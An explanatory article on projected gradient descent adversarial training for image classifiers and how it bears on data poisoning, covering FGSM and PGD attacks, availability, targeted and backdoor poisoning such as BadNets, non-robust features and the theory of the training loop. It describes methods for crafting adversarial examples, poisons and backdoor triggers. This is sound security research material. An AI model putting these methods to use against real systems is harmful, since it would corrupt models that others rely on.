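# Projected gradient descent adversarial training and its effect on data poisoning

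## Attacks at test time and attacks on the training data

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training is a method of training machine-learning classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker changes slightly at test time so that a trained model gets them wrong. The method alters each training example, within a fixed limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible, and then trains the model on the altered example with the correct label. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data to change what the trained model does. Many poisons are also small alterations to images, and some come from the same algorithm that produces adversarial examples, so researchers have asked whether a defence against one attack helps against the other.

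### The classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function F that takes an image, represented as a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The output of F depends on its weights, θ, and a modern network has millions of them. The loss, L(F(x; θ), y), is a number that grows as the prediction for image x moves away from the true label y. Training the model means searching for weights that make the total loss over the training examples small.

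The search relies on a gradient, which is a list of slopes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. Training moves all the weights a small step in the opposite direction, many thousands of times. The loss also has a gradient with respect to the input. With the weights held fixed, this gradient gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became a little brighter. Changing the pixels in the direction of this second gradient produces an image that the model handles worse.

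The attacker must keep the altered image close to the original so that the change isn't obvious, and a norm ball defines "close" precisely. The ℓ∞ ball of size ε contains all inputs in which every pixel is within ε of its original value. Image files store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, which programs usually rescale to between 0 and 1, so a perturbation budget of ε = 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 ball instead limits the straight-line distance from the original, which is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes.

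The sizes of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets can't be compared directly. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 levels on the 0–255 scale, which gives an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows one value to change by half the brightness range, or all 3,072 to change by about 2.3 levels each.

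### Before training or after it

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on classifiers by the stage at which they happen. At deployment the weights are final. The attacker takes an input x with true label y and looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise L(F(x + δ; θ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after each is replaced with the worst input within the attacker's budget. For a large network, researchers can't check every input within the budget, so they estimate robust accuracy by running an attack and counting the inputs the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is, so NIST wants defences tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

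A poisoner has no finished model to attack. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a problem with two levels: the victim will choose the weights that minimise the loss on the training data, and the poisoner must choose the data so that those weights make the model misbehave. Solving this exactly for a neural network would require tracing the effect of each altered pixel through the entire training run. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, call that intractable and instead train a model on clean data, hold it fixed, and run PGD against it to perturb the training images.

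One reason to poison training data is that attackers often can't reach the test input. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a face-recognition system at a staffed security desk, where nobody can alter the camera image. Training data can be easier to reach, since developers collect so much of it from the open web. According to earlier work that *SAGE* (2026) cites, an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset still indexed.

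A poisoner is limited in how much they may change each image and in what share of the training set they may change. The first limit is written ε, and so is the limit a defender sets on the perturbations used in adversarial training. A statement such as "robust at 8/255" therefore means little unless the reader knows whose limit it refers to.

### Three aims of a poisoner

Availability poisoning aims to lower the victim model's natural accuracy across the board. For example, Fowl and colleagues perturbed a photograph of a hen until their fixed model classified it as an ostrich, but kept the label "hen". To a person, the image and label still match. When they perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 94.56% to 6.25%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Random noise within the same budget only reduced accuracy to 90.52%, so the larger drop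 came from the direction of the perturbations. A company or user might alter all their images this way to make published photographs useless to anyone who scrapes them.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen, unaltered test input without affecting its other predictions. Shafahi and colleagues attacked a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. To get a particular fish classified as a dog, they altered a photograph of a dog so that it still looked like the same dog but produced nearly the same internal activations as the fish. Retraining the network's last layer on this picture, labeled "dog", shifted the decision boundary so that the fish was also classified as a dog. They repeated the attack for 1,099 different targets and it worked every time, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average.

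The success of a targeted attack is measured as a rate over many attempts, each with its own target, and the average can hide large differences between them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran a leading attack against 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, once for each of the nine wrong classes, with 1% of the training data poisoned and eight training runs per attack. The mean success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in all eight runs in 58.67% of cases and in fewer than 40% of the runs in 17.44% of cases. A defence tested on only a handful of targets could therefore look much better than it is if those targets are hard to attack, or much worse if they are easy.

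A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a yellow square, about the size of a sticky note, onto training pictures of stop signs and changed their labels to "speed limit". The resulting model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained on clean data. They also stuck a real note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. NIST points out that this attacker needs to plant the trigger in the training data and also show it at test time.

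Evaluating a backdoor requires both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label, and natural accuracy. Natural accuracy alone gives almost no information about the backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing succeeded at least 96.7% of the time, and natural accuracy never dropped by more than 3.3 percentage points. A defence must lower the attack success rate without ruining accuracy, since a model that guesses at random would also have a low attack success rate.

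The stop-sign attack is dirty-label, meaning the poisoner changes labels as well as images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, observed that a person who looked through such data would notice the mislabelled pictures. Clean-label poisoning leaves the labels correct, as with the hen and the dog above. For a clean-label backdoor, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. But a model that can recognise the object can classify these images without relying much on the trigger. Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images hard to classify, in one version with adversarial perturbations, so that the trigger was easier to learn than the object. Clean-label backdoors generally need more poisoned images than dirty-label ones, according to NIST, but the attacker does not need control over the labelling.

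### Robust and non-robust features

If the ostrich perturbation on the hen were meaningless noise, it should affect a model trained on it as little as random noise does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most influential explanation of why it has a larger effect.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful, so it predicts the label but a small perturbation can reverse it.

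A linear feature shows how this can happen. Let f(x) be a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w, and let the average of y·f(x) be ρ. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers y·f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. If this reduction exceeds ρ, the feature is non-robust. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels can easily meet this condition, because the small reductions from each pixel add up.

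Ordinary training has no reason to prefer one sort of feature to the other, since both lower the loss. To show that models do use the non-robust sort, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, to a human eye, nearly every label was wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original images.
2. For each image they picked a new class, either at random or by shifting every class to the next one in the list, so that "dog" became "frog".
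3. They used PGD to perturb the image towards the new class, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.
4. They stored the perturbed image under the new label. A picture of a dog now counted as a frog.
5. They trained a new classifier on this set alone, in the ordinary way, and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

They also ran the experiment with a budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes. Accuracy on the normal test images was as follows.

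| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A model could still recognise frogs when every training image labelled "frog" was a perturbed photograph of a dog. It must have learned from the perturbations, and the features it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs.

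The lower figure, from the shifted labels, is the better evidence. With random labels, PGD may add weak robust features that match the new class. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on robust features only, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images. On the shifted set, the same test gave 6.81%, below chance. In that set, the visible content of each image is consistently paired with the wrong label, so a model that relied on it would fail on normal images. A control experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this. When they computed the perturbations with an adversarially trained model instead of an ordinary one, the shifted set produced a classifier with 5.8% accuracy on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

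They also did the reverse, building a training set that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on this set gave 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with zero for ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% for adversarial training. Changing the data alone can therefore affect how robust a model is, though the gap to adversarial training is large. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with 2.0% against 61.6%, and attributed it to non-robust features that remain in the supposedly robust data.

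The theory does not cover every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues never said it did. Crawford and colleagues distinguish "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit a blind spot in one trained model and mostly fail on copies trained from a different random start. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are truly useful. As *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarizes the argument, these features seem to help only models trained on labelled data. That is a fair limit on their usefulness, but it matters little for poisoned classifiers, which are trained on labelled data.

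The hen image carries non-robust ostrich features under the label "hen", so a model trained on many such images learns to associate those features with hens and then misclassifies real ostriches. Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling each poisoned image with the class its perturbation targeted. Training on the relabelled images restored accuracy almost to the level of clean data, so the poison had acted like wrong labels that a human inspector could not spot.

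### Whether the protection could carry over

Adversarial training is a defence against test-time attacks, but it might also work against poisoning. It penalises a model for relying on non-robust features, which are features that a small perturbation can reverse. If a poison consists of such features, the model might ignore it and learn from the visible object in the image, such as a hen, instead.

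Experiments are needed to show whether a model that has become insensitive to small changes in its inputs also becomes insensitive to changes planted in its training data, and if so, to which ones. Adversarial training simulates a test-time attacker, who perturbs the inputs to a model that has already been trained. A poisoner acts before the model is trained and may know that the victim will use adversarial training. Poisoners also have different goals. In a targeted attack, the target is unaltered at test time, so there is no perturbation for a robust model to resist. In a backdoor attack, the input does contain a trigger, but the trigger can be much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training. A yellow square on a stop sign, for example, changes a few pixels by a large amount and lies far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Gu and colleagues expected in 2017 that backdoors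 would remain possible even if adversarial examples were solved, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them.

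## The min-max objective and the PGD attack inside it

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a model with weights θ on the perturbed image x + δ, whose true label is y. S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, here usually the ℓ∞ ball of size ε. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation in S can cause. E averages these worst-case losses over images and labels drawn from D, the distribution the model will face. This average, ρ(θ), is the adversarial risk, and the outer minimisation is the search for the weights that make it smallest. Without the maximum, the formula would describe ordinary training, which minimises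 the natural risk.

The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image. It is also inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses after seeing the weights, and the defender needs one set of weights that resists all those perturbations. Adding random noise to the training images would replace the maximum with an average over perturbations, which is a much weaker requirement.

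The formula keeps the label y fixed when the image changes, which is only reasonable if ε is small enough that every perturbation in S leaves the image's content recognisable. The distribution D is unknown, so in practice the trainer averages the loss over the training examples. If a poisoner has already altered one of them, the ball S is centred on the altered image.

If the loss is small for every perturbation in S, no attack within S can fool the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues described this as protection against "any adversary" in the preprint's abstract, but against "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the conference version. The conference wording is more accurate because the guarantee covers only perturbations in S. The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum loss over S, and any particular attack gives only a lower bound on it.

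### The one-step attack

Mądry and colleagues trace the idea of minimising a worst case to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1945 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk, and to robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that remain good when their inputs are uncertain. *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (2015) had already applied a min-max formulation to neural networks, but it described the inner problem as hard to solve and approximated the solution with a single step.

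The best-known one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They replaced the loss near x with a straight-line approximation. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then a small perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, the sum of each pixel's slope times its change. With every change limited to ε, the sum is largest when each pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its slope:

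x_adv = x + ε · sign(g).

The sign function returns +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The predicted increase in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and finding the perturbation takes only one gradient computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on the 0–1 brightness scale. One of their neural networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images. When they trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, regenerating the FGSM images as the weights changed, the error on FGSM images fell to 17.9%. Training on images with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel left that error at 86.2%. Random changes are as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, and they mostly cancel out over many pixels, so the noisy images were rarely harder than the clean ones.

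### From one step to many

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM with a small step and clips the image back into the allowed range after each one. The step was a single brightness level, and the number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels. PGD as Mądry and colleagues use it is nearly the same algorithm with a random starting point. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

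1. Choose a random starting point in the ball by adding to each pixel a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. With the weights held fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project the result back into the allowed set. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the limit. If it is outside the valid brightness range, move it to the end of that range.
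5. Return to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

In one line,

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y)) ),

where ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and Π is the projection, which returns the closest point in the allowed set. The algorithm climbs the loss, and the word "descent" in its name comes from treating the problem as minimising the negative of the loss.

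A point inside the ball may not be a valid image, because a white pixel can't become any brighter. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the valid pixel range for ordinary image files as 0 to 255. With an ℓ∞ budget, the ball and this range each limit every pixel separately, so clipping each pixel to both limits gives exactly the closest allowed image.

The step size and the number of steps determine how much of the ball the attack can reach. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 levels and seven steps of 2 levels. The ball is 16 levels wide and seven steps cover at most 14, so a pixel that starts at one edge can't reach the other. On MNIST, they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. For some later tests, they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, which total 2.5ε, enough to cross the ball from any starting point and then keep moving along its boundary.

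### A worked example

Logistic regression on two input pixels is small enough to work through by hand. It computes a score w·x + b and predicts class +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the true label y times the score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. The loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), where log is the natural logarithm.

Let w = (2, −1), b = 0, x = (0.5, 0.2) and y = +1. The attacker uses ε = 0.3 and α = 0.2, and starts at x instead of at a random point to keep the arithmetic simple. The initial margin is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the prediction is correct.

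The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −y·w / (1 + e^margin), which is about (−0.62, 0.31) at the start. Its sign is (−1, +1), so the first step lowers the first pixel by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, giving (0.3, 0.4). Both changes are within the budget, so projection leaves the point unchanged.

The gradient at the new point has the same sign, so the second step leads to (0.1, 0.6). Each pixel is now 0.4 from its original value, which exceeds the limit of 0.3. Projection raises the first pixel to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and lowers the second to 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

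| Stage | Input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| After step 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Step 2, before projection | (0.1, 0.6) | −0.4 | 0.913 |
| Step 2, after projection | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.744 |

The margin is now negative, so the classifier predicts the wrong class. A third step would end at (0.2, 0.5) again after projection, so the attack has converged.

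For this model the exact worst case is available as a check. As with the linear feature in the previous section, the attacker can lower the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The lowest possible margin is therefore 0.8 − 0.3 × (2 + 1) = −0.1, the value PGD reached. For any logistic classifier, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this expression, although the version printed in their paper has the correct sign only for y = +1. A trainer could minimise it directly, without running any attack. They also showed how much damage the worst case can do to such a simple model. A logistic classifier that distinguished threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM digits with ε = 0.25.

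### Why the step uses the sign

Each step should raise the loss as much as possible for its size, and the best direction depends on how the attacker measures size. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), derives the step by choosing, among all moves δ of the allowed size, the one with the largest g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If size means the largest change to any one pixel, as in ℓ∞, each pixel can change by the full α regardless of the others, so the best move is α·sign(g).

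An ℓ2 constraint limits the perturbation's overall length, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. The best step therefore changes the pixels with the steepest slopes most. This step is α·g/‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient g, so it points along the gradient and always has length α. If the perturbation grows longer than ε, projection onto the ℓ2 ball shrinks it to length ε without changing its direction.

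In the two-pixel example, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.3 can lower the margin by at most 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67. The margin stays at least 0.13, so the prediction remains correct, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 was enough to change it.

The raw gradient also has a practical drawback. Its entries are often tiny, and its length varies across images and models, so no single step size suits them all. Taking the gradient's sign or dividing it by its length makes every step the same size.

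Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested whether ℓ∞ attacks need to use the sign of the gradient. They attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255, tuning the step size separately for each method. After seven steps, the model's accuracy was 43.19% with signed steps and 44.54% with raw gradients, so the signed attack was slightly stronger. Signed steps had pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of their allowed range, against 59.1% for raw gradients. On one model with a budget of 16/255, the accuracy gap was wider, at 14.19% with signed steps and 19.11% with raw gradients.

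They attributed much of the raw gradient's weakness to the projection after every step, which discards information about the gradients' size. Their alternative keeps an unclipped running total of the raw steps and clips only a copy, which it uses to compute the next gradient and to produce the final image. It lowered accuracy to 42.88% in the 8/255 test and 13.37% in the 16/255 test. The sign is therefore a convenient and good choice for ℓ∞ attacks, but it isn't necessary.

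### Why one step is not enough for a deep network

In the worked example, a single FGSM step of 0.3 would have reached (0.2, 0.5) directly, so splitting it into smaller steps gains nothing. The loss of a linear classifier depends on the input only through the margin, so the gradient has the same sign at every point, and the direction computed at x remains correct all the way to the edge of the ball.

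A deep network's gradient varies with its input. Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Each combination of active and inactive units gives the network a different linear formula, so its output is piecewise linear. A long step can cross many of these pieces, and the gradient measured at x may then be wrong for most of the step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significantly more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random directions, so the linear approximation FGSM relies on is less accurate in the direction it steps. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step and can change direction.

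In practice, PGD can be a much stronger attack than FGSM. Mądry and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a natural accuracy of 95.2%, using a budget of 8 levels. Its accuracy fell to 32.7% under FGSM and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD. They then trained the same architecture on FGSM images. The new network correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM images, 90.3% of clean images and 0.0% of PGD images. It had learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces, without gaining general robustness. They also found that for smaller budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear within the ball for FGSM to do about as well as PGD.

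They also describe an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70% under FGSM at a budget of 0.7 on the 0–1 pixel scale. Its true robust accuracy must be lower, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

### Evidence that PGD solves the inner problem

Optimisation theory does not guarantee that PGD will find the worst perturbation for a deep network. The loss within the ball can have many local maxima, points where every small move lowers the loss even if it is higher elsewhere. PGD climbs to one of them and stops. If these maxima differed greatly in loss, training on the one PGD reached would not defend against an attacker who found a higher one.

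Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times on the same image from different random starting points, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In sets of 20 runs, the loss rose steadily and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for a given image clustered tightly, and no run ended with a much higher loss than the rest.

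The runs ended at more than one peak. The final points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, as expected for unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along the gradient from that image could not have found them.

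An attacker can therefore use many different perturbations, but they are about equally damaging. So it matters little for training which local maximum of the loss PGD reaches, as long as it reaches one.

The experiment covered only ten images, and all 100,000 runs used the same algorithm, so they could all have missed a high, narrow peak in the loss that gradients don't lead to. Small differences in loss can also determine whether the prediction changes. On the adversarially trained MNIST model, 100-step PGD left an accuracy of 91.8% with one starting point per image and 89.3% with twenty. The extra runs changed the prediction on about one more image in forty, which is why evaluations of a defence usually include restarts. Restarts add little in training, since PGD starts from a new point each time the same image comes up.

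Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved part of what the experiments suggest, namely that with high probability PGD comes close to a local maximum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer and random weights, as at the start of training, and an attacker with a small ℓ2 budget. The hidden layer must be extremely wide, with a width that grows as the number of inputs to the power 5/2. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, 3,072^(5/2) is about 520 million. The theorem doesn't rule out a much higher maximum elsewhere in the ball.

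### The first-order conjecture

First-order attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, use only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the restart experiments that no first-order attack will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If they are right, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack with the same budget, so a defender can train against PGD alone.

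They compared this to cryptography, where a code counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can break it, even if an unlimited one could. Here the limit is on the information the attacker uses, which seemed natural to them because nearly all large-scale optimisation in machine learning relies on gradients. They also expected attackers who can query the model but not access its gradients to do even worse.

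Experiments support the conjecture but do not prove it. Networks trained on the perturbations that PGD found also resisted the other attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, including PGD on a different loss function and perturbations computed on a separate copy of the network. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist. In the talk *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry said the "key caveat" was that they had verified the reliability of their attacks only from the first-order perspective.

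*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact verifier that treats each ReLU unit as a switch that is either on or off and systematically searches the combinations. For each image, it can either produce an adversarial example or certify that none exists. On one MNIST classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, it found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the images and certified all the others. Across the networks in the study, it found more adversarial examples than a strong first-order attack. This shows that a network can resist gradient-based attacks on an image for which an adversarial example exists. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because the verifier isn't a first-order attack.

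First-order attacks can also fail because the gradients are misleading. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) identified three common cases in which such attacks make a model look more robust than it is. The causes include numerical errors when the gradient is close to zero and points where the network has no well-defined gradient. They found inflated robustness estimates even for networks trained in the ordinary way, with no attempt to hide the gradients.

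Mądry and colleagues found an example in their own MNIST model, which they had trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3. When they attacked it with PGD under an ℓ2 budget, they found almost no adversarial examples, even at a budget of 4.5. In an early version of the paper, they took this as a sign of "significant resistance" to ℓ2 attacks. But a budget of 4.5 is enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white, and in the later version they noted that perturbations of this size can change which digit a person sees. No classifier should keep its original answer on such images, so the apparent robustness was suspicious.

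They then tried a decision-based attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels, not its gradients. It fooled the model with much smaller ℓ2 perturbations than PGD did, even though PGD had full access to the weights. They had expected attackers with less information to do worse.

The likely explanation is in the model's first layer. After training, only three of its 32 filters were in use, and each output zero unless a single pixel was brighter than some threshold. This protects against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can't raise a pixel to the threshold if it starts more than 0.3 below. An ℓ2 attacker can, by changing a few pixels by much more than 0.3. But PGD gets no gradient through these filters to guide it toward such changes, because a small change to a pixel below the threshold doesn't affect the filter's output.

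This case is also consistent with the conjecture, since the attack that succeeded used no gradients. But it shows that a model isn't necessarily robust just because PGD found no adversarial examples, which is why later test suites combine PGD with other kinds of attack. The model's ℓ2 robustness was overstated, though it still resisted the decision-based attack better than an ordinarily trained model did.

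## The training loop, its cost and its failures

PGD handles the inner maximisation, and adversarial training alternates it with updates to the weights. The trainer works through the data in batches, which are small random groups of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The learning rate η sets the size of each weight update. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write out the loop for one example at a time. For batches, with k attack steps of size α, it becomes:

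```
start with random weights θ
for each epoch:
    for each batch B:
        for each example (x, y) in B:
            δ = random point in the ball of size ε
            repeat k times:
                δ = δ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y))
                clip δ to [−ε, ε] and x + δ to the valid pixel range
        θ = θ − η · (average over B of ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y))
```

PGD perturbs each batch while the weights stay fixed. The trainer then holds the perturbations fixed while it updates the weights, and discards them afterwards. The weights will have changed by the next epoch, so PGD has to attack each image again. The update uses only the perturbed images, whereas the FGSM training of Goodfellow and colleagues also uses the clean ones.

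### Danskin's theorem

Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any perturbation in S causes on one example when the model has weights θ, and let δ* be the perturbation that causes it. Training lowers φ using its gradient with respect to θ. Although δ* also depends on θ, the training loop treats it as a constant when computing this gradient.

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which this shortcut is correct. S must be closed and bounded, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must vary continuously with θ and δ, and only one perturbation may attain the maximum. Then

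∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y),

and a small enough step against this gradient lowers the worst-case loss.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section illustrates the theorem. Its weights were (2, −1), and the worst input in the ball was (0.2, 0.5), with a margin of −0.1 and a loss of 0.744. With that input held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −(0.2, 0.5) / (1 + e^(−0.1)), or about (−0.105, −0.262). Differentiating the exact formula for the worst-case loss gives the same gradient. An update with η = 1 that leaves b at zero moves the weights to about (2.105, −0.738). The worst-case loss falls to 0.667 and the lowest margin in the ball rises to 0.05, so no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction any more.

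Deep networks meet only the condition on S. The gradient of their ReLU units is undefined at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that this is harmless, because such points take up no volume and training almost never reaches one.

The second problem is that PGD finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest. The update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but may not lower the maximum over the whole ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and cites good results in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the update can be misleading if the perturbation is far from the worst one, and notes that practitioners usually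 stop the inner attack early.

The third problem is that when several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise φ. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that such a step lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Suppose a model has two weights and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and the gradients with respect to the weights are (1, 2) at the first and (1, −2) at the second. If the trainer attacks with the first perturbation and moves the weights by −t·(1, 2), the loss at the first falls by 5t but the loss at the second rises by 3t, so the maximum rises however small t is. Moving by −t·(1, 0), against the average of the two gradients, would have lowered both losses.

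Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed combining gradients from several adversarial examples. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, the set of maximisers can be infinite, so the method looks for the best weighted combination of a finite number of them. On CIFAR-10, the method improved robustness faster than PGD early in training. But ordinary PGD training still gave better results for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales activations. Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why. The case for the standard update is therefore mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss on the training data fall steadily when they used it.

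### Alternating moves that never settle

Adversarial training can also be described as a game in which the attacker picks the worst perturbations for the current weights and the defender then picks the best weights for those perturbations. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this exchange may never converge, even for a linear classifier.

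In their model, each feature has an average of +μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, and it is non-robust if μ is no larger than the attacker's budget ε. With μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the values in one of their experiments, the attacker responds to a positive weight on the feature by shifting it by −0.02 in class +1 and by +0.02 in class −1. This swaps the class averages to −0.01 and +0.01, so the weight that best fits the perturbed data is negative. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, the averages become +0.03 and −0.03, and the best weight is positive again. The defender keeps reversing the weight's sign and never learns to ignore the feature.

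The proof of non-convergence assumes many non-robust features, strong enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and a budget of more than 2μ. The game does have an equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone. At this equilibrium, the classifier gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature only until its average is zero in both classes, so the defender can learn nothing from it.

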